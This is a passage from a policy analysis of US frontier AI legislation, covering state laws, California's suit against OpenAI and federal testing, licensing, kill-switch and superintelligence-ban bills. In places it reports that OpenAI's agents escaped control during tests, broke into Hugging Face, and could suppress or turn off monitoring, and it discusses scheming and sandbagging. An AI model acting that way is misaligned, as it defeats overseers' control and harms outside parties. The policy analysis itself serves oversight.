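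OpenAI itself seems to have seen the problem. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company asked California in August to strengthen the law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential data. That change would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face even if nobody was hurt.

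The definitions may also need updating as training becomes more efficient. By 1 January 2027, and each year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change them. It cannot change them itself, so an outdated threshold would remain until the legislature acted.

No state is known to have enacted a law that names superintelligence. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* groups bills in Michigan and Massachusetts with the three laws, and those bills also center on published safety frameworks. In September, the lead lawmakers behind the three laws went further and urged companies to coordinate the pace of AI development, but their public statement is not binding.

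### Filings and enforcement

There is no public count of the reports that companies have filed under SB 53. The law exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from public records requests. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services, which receives them, must publish anonymized totals of the incidents it has reviewed. Equivalent public reports are due in New York in 2028 and in Illinois in 2029.

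The first known accusation that a company had violated SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group believed OpenAI had broken the law by not following its own safety commitments when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. There is no public record of a fine.

California has no routine way to check such claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

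California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, which he called "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). But both of his claims rest on laws that are older and more general than SB 53, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). One is the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other is the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a whole community. A breach of SB 53 might in principle support the first claim, but Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) does not mention the act.

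The older laws let the state seek more than a fine, which is all it could seek from OpenAI under SB 53. Bonta is asking for only $2,500 per violation, but he also wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

The suit has already made some information public. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint cites more than 80 occasions on which autonomous agents escaped OpenAI's control during the company's tests. The figure comes from OpenAI, and some cases may not have involved an attack on anyone. The Associated Press reports that, according to Bonta, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. That is close to the fourth kind of critical incident, but the public cannot tell whether OpenAI reported it as one. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem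 every major laboratory has found. No court has ruled on the claims.

### The case for one national rule

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 calls for a single national policy on AI. According to UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*, the order's rationale is that 50 different sets of state rules would make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, and hold back innovation. Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week later, as PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) notes. Trump's order does not repeal any state law, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling.

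The argument that state laws form a patchwork is weak against the three frontier laws. They exempt start-ups from most requirements, and their definitions are almost identical. A company that reports incidents within 72 hours and hires an auditor every year would satisfy the strictest version of each rule. California and New York may let companies follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reports instead, and Illinois must do so if the federal rule includes comparable audits. The argument is stronger against the mix of state laws on chatbots, hiring software and other uses of AI.

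Frazier and Thierer make a better argument in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, that a few large states should not impose their will on the rest of the country. Supporters of the Illinois law all but concede that large states can do this. They told Dougherty that the three states have about 20% of the population but 40% of the AI market, enough to create a de facto national standard. Voters in Ohio have no say in who writes that standard, but Congress could replace it if it agreed on a better one. Some conservatives also like what the states have done. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

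The federal government is also much better equipped to do the work, as Bullock argues despite opposing broad preemption. Bullock warns that serious intervention may become necessary within ten years, and possibly within two, and that only the federal government has the money, expertise and constitutional role to carry it out. But it cannot build a competent regulator in a few months.

### The trade in the Great American AI Act

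The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, offers federal safety rules in exchange for limits on state law. Its main safety provisions would do the following:

- CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, would get $100 million a year and become a regulator, separate from the standards institute that houses it.
- Frontier developers would have to publish frameworks and report incidents, in language that partly copies SB 53. The Commerce Department could set minimum standards for the documents, which California cannot.
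- Licensed private auditors would regularly judge whether a developer's safeguards were adequate as well as whether it kept its promises. CAISI would write rules on their conflicts of interest and could revoke their licenses.

In return, for three years states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. They could still enforce laws that apply to everyone and rules on what happens after a model's release. California's suit against OpenAI could therefore probably go ahead, but most or all of SB 53 would be suspended.

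Bullock considers these the best federal safety rules anyone has proposed, but thinks the draft would do more harm than good as written. His argument depends on how courts would read "development," which the draft defines to include setting training objectives, training the model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. Some commentators think this definition would displace only the three frontier laws. Bullock would accept that trade, but he doubts judges would read the text so narrowly.

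Bullock relies partly on *National Meat Association v. Harris*, a case about a federal law that barred states from regulating slaughterhouses. California had banned the sale of certain meat, and the Supreme Court struck down the ban because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses. Similarly, a state might bar companies from offering a chatbot that behaves in some harmful way toward children. If a developer could comply only by training the model differently, a court might treat the rule as a regulation of development. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly displace Colorado's new law on automated decisions and a Texas law against building AI to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also displace many states' rules on chatbots and children.

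He worries more about how a ban would affect laws that states have not yet passed. A three-year ban passed in early 2027 would last until early 2030, and many of the shorter forecasts for AGI fall within that period. As the dangers became clearer, states would probably want to pass laws that were politically impossible in 2026, and they have legislated much more easily than Congress has. If Congress blocked them and then failed to update its own law, the country could be stuck with rules written for weaker models.

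The draft's federal provisions also have gaps. An auditor could find a developer's safeguards inadequate, but Bullock is not sure the draft would require the developer to fix them. The draft's whistleblower section protects only people who report violations of federal law, so it would not protect an employee who disclosed a legal but dangerous project. Trahan's office has signaled that it might fix both problems.

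Someone who expects dangerous AI very soon might still accept preemption in exchange for federal safety rules, as Anton Leicht would have. But the rules don't technically depend on the preemption clause. Obernolte demanded the clause in exchange for his support, and Trahan agreed because Republicans controlled the House. They will no longer control it from January, and several newer federal bills already leave stronger state laws in place.

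## Which bills would test or license frontier models?

Several proposals in Congress would make developers submit their most capable models for examination, but none has become law. A Senate bill from September 2025 would have the Energy Department test models before release, though a company could still release a model that did badly. Proposals from late 2026 would let the Commerce Department keep a dangerous model off the market. One of them would also let federal officials limit how fast a company improves its AI.

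### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, was among the first bills in Congress to define superintelligence. According to a paraphrase by Congress Docket, a site that summarizes legislation, the bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can operate autonomously over the long term, outperform humans at cognitive tasks across domains, and potentially modify itself to get around human control.

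The Senate definition is unusual in including self-modification. Google DeepMind's researchers define superintelligence by performance alone, so a system that outthought thousands of experts would qualify even if it always obeyed them. If every element of the Senate definition is necessary, an equally capable system that could not modify itself would fall outside it. The difference hardly matters in S. 2938, because no company's duties depend on whether its system is superintelligent. The definition mostly determines what the Energy Department advises Congress about. The difference would matter far more in a law that banned superintelligence.

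The duties apply to developers of any "advanced artificial intelligence system", meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The threshold will probably go out of date, because Congress would have to vote on any change.

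The testing would work like this:

1. Within 90 days of enactment, the Energy Department opens a testing program, parts of it classified.
2. The developer takes part and hands over whatever the department requests, including the model's code, training data and parameters.
3. Testers attack the model with methods as sophisticated as the ones people use to bypass safeguards. Independent experts make their own assessments where that is feasible.
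4. The department sends the developer a formal report on the risks and on possible safety measures.

Anyone who released a covered model without meeting these obligations would pay at least $1 million a day, or at least $365 million for a year of unlawful release. By comparison, California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

The testers would look for signs of an "adverse AI incident", which the bill defines to cover loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure, use of the model as a weapon by an adversary, and "scheming", in which a model deceives people by hiding its abilities or undermining their oversight. Attempts count too, so a model's failed attempt to escape from a test would be recorded. The term also covers serious erosion of civil liberties and markets, which the state frontier laws leave out. Hawley said when he introduced the bill that labor protections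 must not "take a back seat to AI". But red teams have no way to test a model's effect on the labor market comparable to the tests that can show within a week whether it will help with a cyberattack.

The ban on release has a large gap because it requires developers to take part in the program but not to pass the tests. A developer could give the department everything it asked for, receive a report that its model schemed repeatedly, and release the model anyway. The bill also defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. OpenAI's models were still under internal evaluation when they broke into Hugging Face, so the ban would not have applied to that use.

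In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) identified this weakness eight months before the attack. MIRI wanted developers to disclose information before they began training a model or used it internally. It still considered the bill a very good start, mainly because the government would learn what the companies had built.

The bill's sponsors treat the tests partly as research for a later law. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight, and then update it every year. The plan would cover standards, licensing, hardware monitoring, and any new agency or funding needed. The department would also have to develop options for government control, including nationalization, in which the state takes over a company or its technology. MIRI welcomed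 this as a sign that the senators took superintelligence seriously. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

### Three proposals of late 2026

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three more ambitious proposals. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

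| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan (D) | Senator Adam Schiff (D) | Representatives Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) |
| Status | July version in committee; revision pending | New Senate bill | Discussion draft |
| Who tests | Private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
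| When | Continuing assessment | Before release | Before internal use and before release |
| How the government can block a model | Emergency order | Refusing approval | Order from the Commerce Secretary |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | Approval required | Yes |

The FRONTIER Act has the longest history of these bills. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Trahan cut the safety provisions out of their draft Great American AI Act and introduced them as H.R. 9925 on 23 July, with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the seven weeks between the draft's release and the bill's introduction fast for Congress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte told Saxena in September that he hoped for a November hearing and a combined AI package ready for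 a floor vote in December.

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Ten days later she had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking. Most known details of the bill therefore come from the July text, and the revision may change some of them.

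The July version sorts developers by size into three tiers, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Dollar amounts cover the previous 36 months, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report serious incidents; publish a report with each new model |
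| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a licensed private verifier |

The spending test improves on the state laws, which use only a revenue test. But a company has to meet both the spending and revenue tests to leave the lowest tier, so a laboratory with investor funding but no revenue would stay there, with no duty to have a safety framework, an auditor or a verifier.

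The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has broader incident-reporting rules than California's SB 53. Under SB 53, a developer must report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The House bill has no such condition, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face. The bill also lets the new regulator, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise the thresholds for compute and money, but not lower them. This protects smaller firms as training budgets grow, but the regulator could not extend the rules to a dangerous model that better algorithms allow somebody to train with fewer than 10^26 operations.

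The verifier would judge whether a very large developer's safeguards achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Under the bill, safeguards meet this standard if they are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each.

In an invented example, a verifier expects a model to bring $300 billion in benefits and sees a 1% chance that it will cause a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 billion, less than the benefits, so the model passes. At a 5% chance, the expected loss is $500 billion and the model fails. A profitable enough model could therefore pass with a risk of disaster that nobody would accept in an aircraft. The people who bear the risk may also not be the ones who benefit. It is also unclear what dollar value the verifier should assign to a disaster that nobody survives.

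Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a license before releasing an advanced model, and private verifiers would do the testing. Schiff had argued for mandatory oversight at a technology summit in October, saying he did not consider "the self-policing moral authority argument" sufficient. According to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, he thought competition between companies made voluntary safeguards hard to sustain. A license requirement addresses that problem better than voluntary safeguards because it applies to every competitor.

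Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills. Federal evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models both before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. It is also the only one of the bills with sponsors from both parties, including Maloy, a Utah Republican.

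The draft is easy to confuse with a bill that Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced on 21 July. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) calls it the Secure AI Development Act. The bill would set up a framework for testing models before deployment, but its system for reporting safety incidents would be voluntary.

SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. For example, a company might ask an AI agent to look for flaws in the company's software, and the agent might break into a hospital's network to get a tool. Today the hospital might have to prove that the developer was careless, which is hard when outsiders can't see how the developer trained the agent. Under SAFE, the hospital could rely on a rule written for this situation, but how much it would still have to prove depends on the bill's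 final wording. That wording will probably matter more to both sides than the general principle.

Hashim and colleagues describe no comparable liability rule in FRONTIER or MONITOR. The July version of FRONTIER preserves generally applicable law, so victims could still bring ordinary lawsuits. Under that bill, the federal government or participating state attorneys general could also seek fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, but the money would not compensate the hospital.

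### What happens if officials do nothing

The three proposals differ most when officials are slow, divided or unwilling to act. MONITOR would keep a model off the market until the government approved it, while FRONTIER would let a developer release a model unless the government intervened. SAFE would set standards that models must meet and give the Secretary power to intervene.

An intervention under FRONTIER would start with evidence of "imminent catastrophic risk", which the July text defines as present or impending. A verifier who found such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order for up to 45 days and, after a written finding, a final order for up to 90 more. After those 135 days, the Secretary would need a new finding to continue. The orders could stop training, internal use and release. A company that violated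 one could owe $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation would be a crime.

The emergency power applies to every frontier developer, including a laboratory with no revenue. But that laboratory would have no verifier to warn officials of a danger, so they would have to learn of it from an incident report, a whistleblower or the press.

The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to federal court in Washington. Congress would receive a copy of every order. The July version also makes these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If it had been law in June 2026, the Commerce Department could not have cited that kind of risk in a private letter to force Anthropic's models offline, though it might still have cited another reason.

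Officials may abuse a shutdown power as well as fail to use it. Charlie Bullock points out that a president who disliked a company could misuse FRONTIER's emergency orders and rulemaking against it. His comment appears in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

In October, Anthropic showed lawmakers a draft bill that would require the Commerce Department to get a federal judge's order before stopping a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The judge could act only against an imminent risk of harm on the scale that the state laws call catastrophic, and only from certain causes, such as a biological weapon. A president would find it harder to pressure a judge than the department. But the government would have to win a court case about a new technology while the model was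 still running, and the developer would have the best experts.

Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than FRONTIER. Zvi thought Anthropic was more worried about the government enforcing rules against it than about the government being unable to enforce them against everyone. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, including California's. Six weeks later, after the elections, Dario Amodei published an outline that would let states keep stricter rules. By then, Anthropic's chances of getting an override through Congress had also changed a lot.

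### Limits on recursive self-improvement

A review before release does little about recursive self-improvement, because that would happen mostly inside companies. Hashim and colleagues describe SAFE as the first bill to deal directly with both pacing and recursive self-improvement. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, impose two kinds of requirement.

First, CAISI could make a company "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing its models. Suppose a company's models double their score on some agreed measure of research ability every four months, which is an eightfold improvement in a year. If they were limited to one doubling a year, the same improvement would take three years, giving safety researchers three times as long to study each step.

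It would be difficult to agree on how to measure progress. METR found in late November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure, and a company under a speed limit would have a reason to make its models look less capable than they were. CAISI could instead limit inputs, such as the number of chips a company uses for experiments or the number of AI agents it assigns to research. Inspectors can count chips, but a company with better algorithms would make more progress with the same chips, so CAISI would have to keep tightening the limit.

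Under the second requirement, CAISI could order a company to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight" over its work. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research and development. A milder rule might require a person to choose the research questions and approve every large training run. Anthropic could probably have complied with such a rule in September, when people still supervised the research that Claude led.

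Much would depend on the word "meaningful". If AI agents sent one researcher 1,000 proposals in an eight-hour day, the researcher would have about 29 seconds for each and could approve them all without understanding any. A useful rule would have to cover how much time reviewers have and what information they get, and probably how often they reject proposals.

SAFE would allow CAISI to impose these limits but not require it to. The administration could leave the powers unused, and President Trump has opposed anything that slows the industry. Amodei has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next. This is less flexible, but if Congress wrote it into law, it would apply without any decision by CAISI. It also requires only a date and a rule about which models count as new, not a measure of capability.

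Other members of Congress would begin by collecting information. Trahan's revision would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, which would inform the government about an automated research program but not stop it. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can research and develop later models on their own. Rep. Whitesides's office presents the bill as a direct response to "Pacing the Frontier", the July letter from AI company employees. Monitoring would give CAISI some of the measurements it would need to set a sensible limit on the speed of AI development later.

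### The AI Kill Switch Act

H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, covers only emergencies. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill is in the House Homeland Security Committee.

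Companies would have to keep the ability to stop their systems and would have to report covered incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown, after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. A company that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day, twice the maximum under FRONTIER.

The bill covers a system if the computing used to train it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. For the bill to apply, the operator must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Read literally, the revenue condition would exempt a new model, which has earned nothing yet. The final text or the department's rules would need to clarify whether income from earlier versions counts.

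The bill might not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face that came just before it. It covers only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and that attack began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. Testers need the exception so they can provoke bad behavior without triggering a federal shutdown each time. Lawmakers could keep it and still cover tests in which the model reaches somebody else's computers.

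A shutdown order also works only on copies that the company controls. If a model had copied itself to other people's machines, turning off the company's servers would leave those copies running.

### When the duties would begin

None of these bills could take effect quickly under the new Congress. Sponsors have to reintroduce them in January 2027, and committees have to hold hearings and settle a text, so passage by mid-2027 would be fast. The table shows what would follow if the president signed each bill on 1 July 2027. For FRONTIER, it uses the July version.

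| Date | What would happen |
|---|---|
| Almost at once | SAFE: the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders |
| 29 September 2027 | S. 2938: the Energy Department's testing program would have to be running |
| 29 September 2027 | AI Kill Switch Act: Homeland Security's rules would be due |
| 28 December 2027 | FRONTIER: rules for safety frameworks and private verifiers would be due |
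| 25 June 2028 | S. 2938: the plan for permanent oversight would reach Congress |
| 1 July 2028 | FRONTIER: large developers would need frameworks and auditors |
| 1 January 2029 | SAFE: most duties would begin |

SAFE's start date comes from the 18-month delay that applies to most of its measures. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the draft's biggest problem. On the shortest forecasts, AI able to replace the best human researchers would arrive more than a year before those measures took effect. The start date is 19 days before the next presidential inauguration, so the Trump administration would write most of the rules and a new administration would have to enforce them almost immediately. If the new administration disagreed with the rules, it could start rewriting them before any company had much experience of complying.

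The delay would give CAISI time to hire evaluators, get them security clearances and write standards that could withstand a court challenge. Companies also need to know the standards before they can design a model to meet them. FRONTIER is faster partly because it requires less. A developer can publish a safety framework long before the government knows how to decide whether a model is safe.

The drafters could shorten the wait without rushing the standards by letting evaluators into the companies within a few months to observe, as METR's staff already do at Anthropic by agreement. What the evaluators learned would help CAISI write better standards, and they might notice an emergency that justified using the halting power. Without these evaluators, the Secretary could hold that power for 18 months with little independent information about when to use it.

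### Cost, secrecy and capacity

The industry's best-known cost figure is for a patchwork of state AI laws, so it is little help in estimating what a federal testing law would cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimates that overriding the state laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so the total depends heavily on the association's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption.

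The firms that face the most paperwork would spend little on it relative to their AI budgets. A company in FRONTIER's top tier has spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years, an average of at least $3.3 billion a year. If verification cost it $50 million a year, a figure invented for illustration, that would be at most about 1.5% of its spending. Rep. Obernolte's office argues in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* that the spending thresholds leave smaller companies free to build products.

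A company that has to wait three months to release a finished model loses three months of sales on top of the cost of the paperwork, and its customers lose whatever the model would have done for them in that time. This objection applies most strongly to MONITOR, which would require approval for every covered model, including the safe ones. FRONTIER would stop only models that officials had a specific reason to fear. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has nevertheless called for mandatory incident reports, liability rules and government power to halt models that pose catastrophic risks.

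Companies fear that the government will leak or lose what they hand over. S. 2938 would let the Energy Department demand a model's parameters, and a collection of every leading model's parameters would be one of the most attractive targets for foreign spies. Testers could reduce the risk by examining models on the developers' own machines, which evaluators inside the companies could do under SAFE.

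FRONTIER would give the public less information than the regulator. Companies would have to publish redacted reports of their compliance audits, but the verifiers' deeper assessments would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026). The regulator would still get unredacted copies. Withholding information from the public is reasonable where a report explains how to defeat a safeguard, but it is harder to justify for the verifier's overall conclusion, which regulators could publish without helping an attacker.

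Putting evaluators inside a company may also conflict with the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches. Bullock saw this problem in the access that Anthropic's draft would have given auditors. SAFE would send in government employees, so its sponsors will probably need to set clear limits on what evaluators may look at and why.

The most serious practical objection is about capacity, because a testing law depends on the quality of its testers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, points out that the July bill establishes its regulator in a single line of the definitions. That official would have to write rules for safety frameworks, license and supervise the verifiers, and decide what counts as a substantial change to a model.

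The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a related weakness in a framework proposed by OpenAI. Under that framework, CAISI would test every frontier model, but a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. If CAISI were understaffed, models could be released before it finished testing them. MONITOR would avoid this problem if it always required approval, but then understaffing would delay safe models. Congress would have to pay for enough testers to prevent both problems.

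People who agree that good tests are lacking disagree about who should develop them. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, which discusses FRONTIER's parent draft, argues for private verifiers because good tests do not exist yet. Several firms would try different methods, and the government could revoke the licenses of those that do badly. King's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* adds that this keeps technical standards out of the statute, where they would soon be obsolete.

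Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues instead that the government has to do this kind of testing first, because there is no private market for it yet, and can transfer the work later. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that with only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent.

For the first few years, the case for government testers seems stronger. Five customers are too few to support much competition among verifiers, and a verifier that lost one of them might lose a fifth of its business. FRONTIER tries to keep verifiers strict by letting the regulator revoke the license of any verifier whose approved models turned out to be unsafe, unless it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix. Congress's auditors would also report each year on how independent the verifiers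 were. But the penalty would come only after a failure. SAFE's evaluators would not be paid by the company, but they would depend on Congress for their budget and on the president's appointees for their instructions, so FRONTIER's court review would be worth adding to SAFE.

### Prospects in the next Congress

Democrats will control both chambers from January, but they cannot pass a testing law alone. With 56 Senate seats, they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. To override a Trump veto with every member voting, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. AP reports that some skeptical Republicans may help. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes openings for bipartisan legislation, though divided government makes its scope and timing uncertain.

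Audits and disclosure have the broadest support. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena in September that both large developers and safety advocates favored them. In a statement posted by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute called the July FRONTIER bill the strongest federal proposal so far, but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Trahan's revision mostly meets that condition. It may also lose her Obernolte's support, and with it the Republican votes she needs.

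Lieu wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act soon. He says it could do so before the current session ends on 3 January, and if it doesn't, he will have more influence over the House agenda as chair of the Democratic caucus. He is also drafting a separate bill on testing, audits and disclosure.

According to Lau and colleagues, Bloomberg reported in July that White House officials were considering a body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority to vet frontier models. That authority is a private organization that sets and enforces rules for stockbrokers under federal supervision. A similar body for AI would suit Trump's preference for industry self-policing better than a licensing agency. But he would almost certainly need an act of Congress to give it binding power over every frontier developer.

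## What would a ban on superintelligence prohibit?

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence in the United States. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September 2026 and released its text (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) on 23 September. The bill would also pause work on the largest AI models below that level until a new federal department has written rules for them. The testing bills, by contrast, would still let companies try to build superintelligence, although the government could stop a model it found dangerous.

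A ban on superintelligence has to define something that nobody has built. The sponsors changed their definition between the announcement and the bill, and the first version may have covered AI that people were already using.

### The data center moratorium

Sanders had already tried to slow AI by stopping the construction of new data centers. On 25 March 2026 he introduced S. 4214, the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which he announced with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat. In the text published by the U.S. Senate (2026), the moratorium lasts until Congress enacts a law that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence". According to Legisletter's *S. 4214* (2026), the freeze would also cover expansions, and Congress would have to set national rules on safety, jobs, utility costs, pollution and labor standards before it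 could end. The bill went to the Commerce Committee and had no cosponsors a month later.

A moratorium on new data centers is fairly easy to enforce, because large construction sites are hard to hide and no court has to decide what counts as superintelligence. It could also win over voters who oppose data centers for local reasons. But companies could keep training stronger models in existing data centers, while a new one meant for ordinary chatbots could not open. The September bill restricts the AI systems themselves, which more directly addresses the danger its sponsors describe, but such a restriction is much harder to define.

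Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has planned a separate bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, but it has no known public text. On the day the ban's text came out, Khanna called for "basic inspections and safety standards" agreed with China, according to Roll Call. That suggests he is more interested in oversight than prohibition, though one statement is weak evidence of what an unpublished bill contains.

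### Two definitions in three weeks

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary by Sanders and Casar dated 3 September, gives the first definition of superintelligence. A press release of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, gives the later one. Each definition has two tests, and a system that meets either counts as superintelligence.

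| | 3 September | 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Level of ability | "match or exceed" human performance | "exceeds" human performance |
| Breadth | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | "most domains" |
| Systems just short of the level | Covered if someone can "easily" modify them to reach it | Not mentioned |
| Power to do harm | Can plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, including by "overthrowing or undermining" the US government | Can destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |

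The later wording is narrower in almost every respect. A system that matched human performance at everything but never exceeded it would meet the first definition but not the second. "Most" also sets a clearer minimum than "a broad range", which could mean a third of all domains or nearly all of them.

Without the clause about easy modification, a company could legally have built a system that was one simple update away from superintelligence. But the clause would have made developers responsible for predicting what other people might add to their models, which is especially hard if anyone can download the models.

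The change may have been more a correction than a retreat. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement Sen. Bernie Sanders's office released with the first summary, described the banned systems as ones that "surpass human intelligence". So the sponsors published two different standards on the same day, and the bill kept the stricter one.

Neither version specifies which humans to compare the AI with. In an invented example, testers measure a model in 20 fields of mental work.

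| Compared with | Ahead | Level | Behind | First definition | Later definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A typical adult | 15 | 3 | 2 | Covered | Covered |
| A professional in each field | 8 | 5 | 7 | Probably covered (13 of 20) | Not covered (8 of 20) |
| The best person in each field | 1 | 1 | 18 | Not covered | Not covered |

The new wording changes the outcome only in the middle row. The choice of comparison matters more, and the published definitions don't specify it. The later version also lacks a word like "substantially". Read literally, it would cover a system slightly better than an average person in 11 of the 20 fields. Most researchers would call such a system AGI at most, and it is far below Google DeepMind's standard for superintelligence.

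Current models may well meet the first definition. Axios noted that OpenAI released Astra on the day Sanders announced the ban, and that the company's president thought it might qualify as AGI. Anything that counts as AGI would match human performance across a broad range of tasks, so Astra would meet the first definition if OpenAI's president was right.

"Human performance" could also mean what competent specialists can do. Astra might then fall outside even the first definition, because AI agents were still failing at open-ended research in 2026. Both readings are reasonable, so a court would have to choose between them.

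The bill's test about power to do harm has a different weakness, which is that nobody can run it. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes it as covering a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Evaluators would have to infer whether a system could do that from narrower abilities such as hacking, persuasion and biological design, and they would disagree about how much of each was enough. Still, the test could catch a system that the intelligence test would miss, such as one that was brilliant at designing pathogens and releasing them through automated laboratories but poor at everything else.

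### Definitions in other US texts

Other American texts use the same words for quite different things.

| Text | Term | What it covers | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2604, July 2025 | AGI | AI with the potential to "match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks" | The subject of a Pentagon committee |
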